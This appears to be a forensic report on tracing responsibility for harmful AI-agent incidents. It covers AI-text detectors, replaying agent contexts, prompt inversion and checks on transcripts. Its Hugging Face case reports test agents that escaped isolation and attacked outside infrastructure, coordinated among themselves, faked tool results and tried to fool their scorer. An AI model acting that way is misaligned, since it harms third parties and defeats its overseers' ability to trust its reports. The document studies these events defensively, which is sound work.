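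"Injected text" is therefore a good answer for the agent's part in the incident, which was to expose credentials. In a separate act, an unknown party then used the token to publish the release. The release also depended on the agent having access to credentials it didn't need for sorting issues, and on a token that should no longer have worked.

### Hugging Face: tracing the intruder

In July 2026 an intruder got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained internal data and credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company's logs held more than 17,000 events across many short-lived sandboxes, but it did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open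 model without safeguards. Both guesses assume an attacker who wanted to break in. Like the activity record in the Rathbun case, the logs were good evidence that a machine had carried out the intrusion but poor evidence of who, if anyone, had asked for it.

OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on agents that it believed were isolated. According to its August 2026 technical report, an alert on 19 July led its security staff to one of these test runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. Willison (2026), who reconstructed the timeline from a conference talk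 by OpenAI, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

The matching credentials alone would not have been enough to identify the agents, because some were already exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI writes only that the match made it possible that both companies were looking at the same incident. But Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. Another intruder would have had little reason to use either. Hugging Face had also gathered its logs before it knew of any link to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have influenced them. The identification of the agents is the best-supported finding in any of the four cases.

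### Whether anyone had asked for the intrusion

Hugging Face's logs contained some hints about the agent's purpose. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive call to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. This is consistent with agents exploring what they could do, but also with instructions from a careful human attacker, so it doesn't establish who asked for the calls.

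The prompts and transcripts are much more direct evidence, and OpenAI let outsiders read them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate.

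The instructions for the agents' ExploitGym tasks told them to use one specified vulnerability against the assigned target and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task, though they scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts on this point. The agents' reasoning is still more believable than an explanation produced afterwards, because they were eager to doctor the record of their actions but showed no interest in doctoring their reasoning.

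Investigators found no human request, but the agents did make requests of one another. An AI-assisted classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 25 joined partly because another agent had assigned them to, and 97 were seeking information about the scorer, the program that would grade them. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to go back to the agent that started the message board, which had found a restricted dataset and asked whether anyone could open it. Because the requests trace back to an agent rather than a person, the group's action as a whole looks agent-initiated on Gruber and Hilgert's scale. An individual agent that joined because another told it to is harder to place, since it was responding to another agent's text in its context. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, but whether that explains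 their compliance was outside the scope of the investigation.

OpenAI's choices as operator also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the expected tools failed. It reports that in preliminary experiments after the incident, running agents with the system prompt and scaffolding of its Codex product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. If so, the bare test setup was a cause alongside the model. However, this result suits OpenAI commercially because it reassures customers, and it may not apply to the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI stopped running on 25 July.

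The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their sample, this was the main motive for about 60% of agents, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not check this classification in detail, and the two motives overlap. Still, their account is arguably more worrying than OpenAI's, because it describes agents preparing to deceive an evaluator rather than stealing answers.

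### The owner's control over the evidence

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered and could redact any non-public information from the published report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not query the main model. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

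The investigators found a good way to test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 to a transcript in the set, though a closer search by OpenAI later raised this to six. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, and a new sample indicated that the agents in the enlarged collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Both the transcripts and the board messages came from OpenAI, but hiding an agent would have required removing it from both.

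Complete records can still contain false information. At least 96 of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, it failed to spell out that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description. Hugging Face had analysed its logs with an unrelated open model because the commercial ones refused to process the attack data.

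Owners' statements also differ in how much they prove. xAI would probably have called the May change unauthorised whether or not a manager had approved it, so its use of the word is little evidence that no manager had. OpenAI had little reason to claim an intrusion that its agents had not committed, so its admission is stronger evidence. But admissions can be selective. xAI drew attention away from its model by accepting a fault in the prompt, and OpenAI did something similar for its products by emphasising missing safeguards. Rules on what operators must record and keep would make selective admissions harder.

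| Incident | What settled the source, as far as anything did | What outsiders could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI's statement, which fits the off-topic replies | The wording of the change, who made it and whether anyone approved it |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI's removal tests on three named lines | The test results, and how much the model contributed |
| Cline, February 2026 | Public GitHub and npm records, Khan's account of the flaw and Cline's admissions | The agent run that exposed the token, and who was behind it |
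| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Matching records at two companies, then prompts and reasoning that outsiders read | OpenAI's account of the training, and its experiments with product safeguards |

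## Telling model-written text from human-written text

When an operator's records are missing or disputed, investigators may have only the text itself. Shambaugh judged from reading the article about him that a machine had written it. Detectors are programs that make the same judgement by measuring features of the text. The best current ones almost never mistake a person's writing for a model's, but they miss a good deal of model-written text. Detectors can only indicate whether a model wrote the text, not whether someone instructed it to or what caused the output.

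### How detectors work

A language model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability. A detector can therefore run a suspect text through a model of its own and see how probable each token was, given the ones before it. The usual summary is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the detector's model gives to token $x_t$. If every token had a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity would be 4, and at 1 in 20 it would be 20. Low perplexity points towards a machine.

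People write predictable text too, for example in contracts, so newer methods use comparisons instead of perplexity alone. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and checks whether they lower its probability, because a model's own wording tends to be more probable than slight variations on it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Binoculars in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a second figure, which is higher when one model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that another model predicts at each point. This corrects for subjects on which even a model's next word is hard to guess.

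These methods need no training examples. But Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that they work best with the model that wrote the text. An investigator may not know which model that was. The operator of MJ Rathbun, for example, switched between several. The detector also lacks the agent's context, so it can assign a low probability to a word that was almost certain given the pages of instructions the agent had.

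Trained classifiers, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, are neural networks that learn to tell human text from model text using labelled examples. To reduce false positives, Pangram looks for human texts that its classifier wrongly flags as AI, has a language model write a counterpart to each, and retrains the classifier on both (Emi and Spero, 2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*). Classifiers need retraining as new models appear. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text as human, AI or mixed, and their error rates depend heavily on how a study counts the mixed label.

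### A limit on every detector, and the reply

In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether detection had a future. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the overlap between human and model text limits even the best possible detector. They measured the overlap by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\left|M(s)-H(s)\right|$$

Here $M(s)$ is the probability that a model would produce the text $s$, and $H(s)$ is the probability that a person would. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

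AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance. The curve plots the share of model texts the detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen model text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

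At any threshold, the share of model texts caught can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. Taking the area under that ceiling gives the bound:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 when TV is 0.2, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 when TV is 0.5. The limit is stricter for anyone making an accusation, because they need a low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can detect more than 21% of model texts when TV is 0.2, or 51% when it is 0.5.

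Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between model-written and human-written text to shrink as models learned to write more like people. Their evidence came from small synthetic experiments and from four sizes of GPT-2, a model released in 2019. The estimated distance between GPT-2's output and ordinary web text decreased as the model's size increased.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but applied it to many texts from the same source. Small differences add up over a collection, so its total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts $n$ grows. If a single text has distance $\delta$, reaching an AUROC of $\epsilon$ takes a number of texts of the order of

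$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

Halving the total variation distance between model-written and human-written text quadruples the number of texts needed to tell them apart. In an invented example, a detector flags 60% of posts by agents and 40% of posts by people, and this 20-point gap is the largest that a distance of 0.2 allows. A verdict based on one post is wrong 40% of the time. A majority verdict is wrong about 15% of the time over 25 independent posts, and about 2% over 101. A longer text also helps, because it gives the detector more evidence.

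Chakraborty and colleagues had social media bots in mind, and an agent with a long posting history is a similar case. However, the agent's posts share a system prompt and often a subject, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent texts. A verdict based on the pooled posts also applies to the account as a whole, not to any single post. If an operator wrote one defamatory article by hand and the agent wrote everything else, the pooled verdict would still be that a machine wrote the posts.

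### Error rates in 2026

Detecting ordinary model-written prose has mostly not become as hard as people feared in 2023. In July 2026, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues reported in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that their company's new classifier had an AUROC of 0.9916, a false-positive rate of 0.0041% (about 1 human text in 24,000) and a false-negative rate of 0.34%. By the bound above, that AUROC requires a TV of at least 0.87, so human and model text remained far apart in the company's test. One likely reason is that companies train current assistants further to answer in a particular manner, whereas GPT-2 only imitated web pages.

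These three figures cannot all describe one score on one set of texts, because a detector that caught 99.66% of model texts with almost no false positives would have an AUROC of at least 0.996. The low false-positive rate, at least, has some outside support. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages captured before 2022, when almost no pages contained model text, and it flagged two. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that prompted frontier models can now also detect model text with few false positives.

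Older detector versions did worse on admissions essays, a harder kind of text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. It treated the essays from the first three years as human-written, so any of them flagged as AI-written counted as a false positive. The ranges below cover those three years.

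| Detector and labels counted as AI | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.1, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram 3.1, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero 3.9, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero 3.9, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

Counting "mixed" results as AI raised Pangram's errors per essay at least tenfold. The highest figures come from 2022, when the deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of those flags may be correct. Visokay and colleagues also counted "mixed" as AI when they checked Pangram 4 on web pages, and their results suggest that the newer version has largely fixed the problem. But web pages may be easier to classify than application essays, and running version 4 on the same essays would show which explanation is right.

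A false flag also becomes more likely as an investigator tests more texts. At an error rate of 2.8% per text, a detector would wrongly flag at least one of 50 human-written files about three times in four, if the errors were independent. An investigator who searches an agent's whole folder and reports only the flagged file has much weaker evidence than the error rate for one text suggests.

Before testing, Isley and colleagues removed formatting marks, headers and copied essay prompts that document conversion had left in the essays. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. Agents' posts and configuration files contain a lot of similar formatting, so an investigator should test them with and without it.

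### Missed model text

Detectors achieve their low false-positive rates partly by not flagging doubtful texts. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of abstracts that a model had rewritten. The share missed depended strongly on which model version did the rewriting. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 detected only 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs. Even on RAID, a general benchmark of text from mostly older models, figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13%.

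A flag is therefore much stronger evidence of model writing than a "human" label is of human writing. At the error rates for the rewritten abstracts, a flag is at least 2,700 times more probable if a model rewrote the text than if a person wrote it unaided. That ratio is uncertain because it is based on a single false positive, and it could be nearer 500. A "human" label is only two to four times more probable for a human abstract than for a rewritten one.

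Running a second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and a free Pangram model both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But Pangram 4 tended to miss the same model-written texts as the free Pangram model, so if both call a text human, the second result adds little evidence.

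### What counts as AI text

These error rates are calculated on the assumption that either a person or a model wrote each text. Agents' files often mix the two, because operators draft instructions with chatbots and agents edit their own configuration. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) introduces AITDNA, a dataset for studying such mixtures. For the dataset, 99 people wrote short essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded every edit, prompt and model response. Each participant wrote first without help and then with one of five language models, which could continue the text or revise a chosen passage.

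The researchers discarded texts into which a participant had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, which left 362 of 452. They knew the origin of every token from the recordings. On average, a model wrote about half of a text's tokens, and the text switched between human and model passages 23 times.

They then scored the same detectors against several definitions of AI text. The score, F1, combines the share of AI items a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. As the false-positive columns show, both products did well on whole documents and badly on definitions that depend on what the writer asked for or what the model contributed.

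| What counts as AI text | Pangram F1 | Pangram false positives | GPTZero F1 | GPTZero false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its tokens from a model | 0.932 | 15.5% | 0.908 | 11.5% |
| A sentence with at least half its tokens from a model | 0.850 | 33.5% | 0.869 | 18.1% |
| A passage whose word pairs are absent from the human-only texts | 0.743 | 41.9% | 0.726 | 37.1% |
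| A model sentence that answers the task or supplies a key idea | 0.436 | 56.1% | 0.448 | 50.0% |
| A model sentence from any request beyond polishing | 0.250 | 60.1% | 0.255 | 54.3% |

The 15.5% false positive rate in the first row is well above the rate for the admissions essays, but much of the difference may come from how false positives were defined. Dycke and colleagues counted "mixed" labels as AI and counted any document with less than half its tokens from a model as human. If a model had written 40% of an essay and Pangram correctly labelled it "mixed", that counted as a false positive.

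The last row is the most relevant to agents. Under its definition, a sentence counts as human if the participant wrote it and asked the model only to correct the grammar, but as AI if the model wrote it in response to a request for a new counter-argument. The two sentences may look equally machine-made, and the difference is in the prompt, which the detector does not have. Pangram scored 0.250, even lower than the 0.567 of ADAL, an open detector that flagged 99.9% of the sentences that counted as human. The essays were harmless and the detectors were not built for this task, but the result is fairly direct evidence that wording does not reveal the request behind it.

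Most of the open detectors also did badly on whole documents. Seven of the eight wrongly flagged more than 95% of the documents that counted as human, and six scored no better than a rule that calls every document AI. This was partly due to badly set thresholds, since Log Rank, for example, ranked the texts reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.825. Anyone using such a tool on an agent's files would first have to set the threshold on similar files of known origin.

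### Short texts, edited texts and groups of writers

Visokay and colleagues write that detectors are weakest on short text, and they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. GPTZero gives no result for some sentences because they are too short. Much of the evidence in agent cases is similarly short. The SOUL.md file in OpenClaw's sample run has 912 characters, and a planted instruction may be a single sentence. When the harm is a deleted database, the only text may be a command, which a person and a model would write identically.

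Light editing by a model can make a person's text look machine-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and they flagged none of the originals. After a language model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags correctly indicate that a model changed the wording, but a reader who concludes that a model supplied the ideas would be wrong.

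GPTZero and Pangram also disagree on edited or partly generated text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. The study used Pangram's version 2, which is now two generations old. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that deliberate evasion is also possible.

Evidence of unfairness to particular writers depends heavily on the detector's age. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors available then were biased against people writing in a second language. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate in the pre-ChatGPT essays for international applicants or for those who had taken English-language tests. Emi and Spero wrote in 2024 that Pangram had no such bias, but *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes version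 3.3, from May 2026, as having fewer false positives on non-native writing, so earlier versions may have had some bias.

Free tools can still be much worse. The open Pangram model wrongly flagged as model-written 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered by website, so Visokay and colleagues suspect that page templates caused them, not the writers' style. An investigator who relied on this model would still risk wrongly accusing the owners of bilingual sites far more often than others.

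### What a verdict can show about an agent

Detection is most useful for exposing a person who poses as an agent. If a detector labelled the MJ Rathbun article human, the strength of that evidence would depend on how often the detector misses model-written text of that kind. At the miss rate in Pangram's own report, the label would be almost 300 times as likely if a person had written the article as if a model had. The ratio would be about 8 at the miss rate for RAID and about 2 at the worst rate for rewritten abstracts. An "AI" label would do no more than strengthen Shambaugh's case that no human typed every word.

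A detector can also help establish whether a person wrote a configuration file. An investigator should first remove any lines that came with the software, because their style is not evidence about the operator. If the detector labels the rest model-written, the agent may have edited its own file, or the operator may have asked a chatbot to draft it, and responsibility differs greatly between the two cases. If the detector labels the text human-written, the operator still may not have written it, because an agent can copy a stranger's sentence into its instructions.

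An "AI" label on a piece of text is weak evidence that someone planted it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026, *Synthetic Sources?*) found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines appeared to be AI-generated. An agent that browses the web therefore reads a lot of model-written text that nobody planted to steer it. An attacker can also write an injection either by hand or with a model.

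If the model wrote the output regardless of which source was responsible, as in the mailed client list example, a flag still has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even with Pangram's improvement from version 3 to version 4.

The exception is an agent that copies text written by a person. If one paragraph of an otherwise machine-written email is clearly a person's work, the agent probably took it from something in its context, which could be the operator's instructions, a user's message or an attacker's page. The detector can't identify which, but the investigator can search for the paragraph's exact wording in the agent's files and the pages it had read.

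## Re-running the model and comparing candidate prompts

A detector works from the output text alone, so it can't show what prompted it. An investigator who has the agent's context can run the model on it again and check the output, as xAI did when it removed parts of Grok's instructions in July 2025. When the original context is missing, the investigator can compare candidate prompts or try to infer the context from the output.

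### Replaying the recorded context

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The investigator restores the model's full context at one step, changes one thing (a tool result, an earlier message, the agent's action or the model itself), and lets the agent continue. The investigator repeats this many times and counts how often the harm occurs. The tools have to be simulated, because real ones would send the e-mail again on every replay.

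In an invented example, an agent mails out a client list after reading a web page. It does so in 40 of 100 replays with the page in its context, and in none of 100 with neutral text in place of the page. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates consistent with the count that can also be calculated for counts of zero, is 31% to 50% with the page and 0 to 3.7% without it. Using the lowest rate with the page and the highest rate without it, at least (31 − 3.7)/31, or 88%, of the harmful runs needed the page. If the replays resemble the original run, the probability that the page made the difference in that run is also at least 88%.

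Suppose instead that the harm never occurs in 300 replays of the full context. Its true rate could still be about 1%, because a harm with that rate would fail to appear in 300 runs about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, an agent that handles a thousand such requests a day would cause about ten incidents daily. Some real incidents are rare events of this kind. When Wang and colleagues had models choose the first harmful step again, in 14 of the 208 harmful sessions the same model seldom or never repeated the mistake.

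Removing a passage also shortens the context, which could itself change the model's behaviour. To control for length when an edit added text, such as a warning, Wang and colleagues compared it with a neutral note of equal length. They found that removing an attacker's text at least halved the harm in 13 of the 208 sessions, and removing other third-party text did so in 21 sessions that had no attacker.

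Those counts are probably too low. Wang and colleagues also required that the Wilson intervals for the harm rate with and without the edit not overlap. With five repeats of each version, the intervals separate only if the harm falls from five out of five to none. A planted page that raised the harm rate from 20% to 70% would pass this test only about one time in twenty. An investigator with one incident to explain can run hundreds of repeats, and should.

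### Choosing where to restart

Shah points out that when a replay restarts at an early step, the agent also remakes every later decision. An early step can then seem important just because the replay gave the agent another chance at the decision that mattered. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome.

In Shah's example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. Shah looks for the cause at the decision because re-running that step can still prevent the refund, whereas the outcome is settled by the time the agent calls the tool. Shah has validated this rule for locating the cause only on small artificial systems with a known answer.

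Long replays also need material that the original run didn't record. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's original choice at the first step and let the agent continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs made the same choice only 28% of the time, and they were on quite different pages. An investigator would need copies of pages that the agent never visited in the original run. Replaying only the harmful step avoids this problem but misses any effect the passage had on earlier steps.

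Removing the user's request also helps, since the user may be the source. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step in four versions: as recorded, with the user's request masked, with the tool result cleaned of instructions, and with both changes. If the harmful action still occurs when the request is masked but disappears when the tool result is cleaned, the tool result is causing it.

These replays show how often a given context produces a given output, but not whether the agent received that context during the incident. An operator who added a fake malicious page to the log afterward would get the same 40 harmful replays in 100.

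### What a replay may be missing

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load, which changes how many users' requests are processed together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different result. In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. When the lab modified the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 runs produced the same answer.

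A tiny numerical difference can change a word when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware setup, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Everything after that word can then differ. Across 12 setups, the length of one reasoning model's answers to hard mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for an open-source server. An investigator using a commercial service usually can't choose 32-bit arithmetic or a repeatable mode.

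Variation between runs is less of a problem for estimating harm rates, because repeated sampling already allows for chance. But it means that a single re-run with a different result is no evidence that a log is false.

Mistakes in restoring the agent's environment are easier to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Replays from the same saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing replays with each other would not have exposed the error, so an investigator should first check an unaltered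 replay against the original log. However, the final outcome was the same in every case, and the experiment used a fixed program instead of a model, so it does not show how much such errors distort harm rates.

The original model may also be unavailable. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, did not have access to the main model involved. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers also change hosted models without notice. Using a newer model instead can hide a real cause. In 51 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, none of the five current models they tested repeated the harm. Older or weaker models repeated it in 23 of those 51 with no other change. In one of these 23 incidents, an agent transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet.

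Another 16 recurred after Wang and colleagues corrected the rebuilt version, for example by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. Some injection attacks needed the product to display an image from the agent's reply, because loading the image sends the stolen data to the attacker. The remaining 12 never recurred, mostly because the public reports left out what led up to the harmful step. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence against a suspected cause unless the investigator has the original model and the full context.

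Web pages change too, and an attacker has good reason to take down a malicious one. An agent may also have rewritten its memory notes since the incident. An investigator who has to guess at the original text should try several plausible versions, because each result applies only to the version tested.

### Comparing candidate prompts

Sometimes the output survives and the question is which of a few prompts lay behind it. An investigator might suspect that an agent was running on a combative SOUL.md and not the default one. Sampling won't settle this directly, since even the right prompt would almost never reproduce a long article word for word. But anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate how probable the article was under each prompt:

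$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the candidate prompt with the rest of the context, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the text. The investigator feeds the text through the model once with each prompt. Dividing the two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio. An invented example with five tokens shows how it builds up:

| Token | Probability, default file | Probability, combative file | Ratio |
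|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| will | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| not | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| stand | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |
| down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.125 |

The ratios multiply to 67.5 in favour of the combative file. Small differences compound over a whole article. If each of 1,000 tokens were 1% more probable under one prompt, the ratio would be about 21,000.

That sensitivity is also the method's weakness. If a small mistake in the investigator's reconstruction of the context favours one candidate, that error multiplies too. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for checking whether a service runs the model it advertises, had to allow for default system prompts and sampling settings, which shift such scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities vary between runs, mostly when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Random variation should largely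 cancel out over a long text, but the error from a missing message in the context won't. If the model reasoned privately before it answered, the investigator needs that reasoning as well.

The comparison also produces a winner when every candidate is wrong. If the operator had simply typed an order for the article, the combative file might still beat the default one. A score from *API-TAIL* can serve as a check on this:

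$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

A token's surprisal $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of its probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens sampled from the model at that point. If the model wrote the text from the assumed context, $z$ should usually be close to 0. A value above 3 for every candidate suggests that the true context, or the true model, is not among them. A low value is less informative, because the text may be unremarkable under many prompts.

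Before relying on either number, the investigator should generate texts from each candidate prompt and check how often the method identifies the prompt that produced each text. This requires public model weights or the provider's help.

### Recovering an unseen prompt

An investigator who has no candidate prompts can try to reconstruct the prompt from the output. Researchers call this language model inversion, and usually train a second model to do it. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that the probabilities a model assigns to its next token reveal a good deal about the preceding text. In 2024, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced output2prompt, which uses about 64 text outputs from the same prompt instead of probabilities.

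Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, returned to using next-token probabilities but tracked them over many tokens. This works better partly because models tend to echo their prompts as they generate more text. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict text backwards, so it can start at the end of a single response and work back through the prompt.

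| Method | Needs | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Probabilities for one token | 17–23% (Llama 2 Chat) |
| output2prompt (2024) | About 64 text outputs | 21% (Llama 2 Chat) |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities for up to 64 tokens | 51% (Llama 2 Chat), 33% (Llama 3 Instruct) |
| Suhail and colleagues | One text output | 65% (Qwen3-0.6B), 17% (Llama 2 Chat) |

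The last row comes from a different, much smaller test of 100 prompts. Its 65% applies to a very small model and prompts of around 25 to 30 tokens, whereas the system prompt in OpenClaw's sample run has about 9,600 tokens. Nazir and colleagues found system prompts much harder to recover than users' requests. Even after further training on similar prompts, their best word-overlap score for system prompts was 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

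If the agent is still running, questioning it may work better. *Just Ask* (2026) extracted a version of Grok's system prompt that closely matched the meaning of the one xAI had published (similarity 0.89). A score like that shows that the general content is right, but it can't establish whether the prompt contained one particular line, which is often what an investigation depends on. The operator may also have changed the prompt since the incident.

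Different prompts, such as a direct order and a combative SOUL.md, can lead to the same text. This is the main difficulty, and better methods will not remove it. Suhail and colleagues therefore define success as finding any prompt that makes the model respond in a similar way. They also cite work suggesting that a model's internal state identifies its input exactly, but the published text retains only one chosen token from each step, so much of that information is lost. A recovered prompt is best treated as one more candidate to test, and even knowing the exact prompt would not establish whether the operator, a user or an attacker supplied it.

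### Checking that a transcript is genuine

An operator may hand over a complete transcript that the investigator has reason to distrust. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether the stated model and prompt produced it. When a model picks a token at random, the software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, prompt, settings and model, a verifier can work out which token the software should have picked at each point. The verifier feeds in the transcript's own earlier tokens each time, so one rounding difference doesn't carry over to later tokens.

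In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched, even though hardware varied. The method could also detect within 300 tokens that a provider had run a compressed version of the model. They were checking providers and did not test doctored prompts. Deleting an operator's order from the transcript should produce mismatches wherever the order had affected the output's wording, but removing a line with little influence might go unnoticed.

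The seed must be fixed in advance. Otherwise an operator who wanted to blame the model could run a harmless context with hundreds of seeds, keep the one run that produced harmful output, and present a transcript that passes every check. If nobody recorded the seed, a verifier can check how probable the tokens were instead, but Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature.

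A record of the model's internal activity is not enough to prove that the model generated a text. Someone could write the text by hand, run the model over it and save the resulting activity. The record would then match perfectly when the model was re-run.

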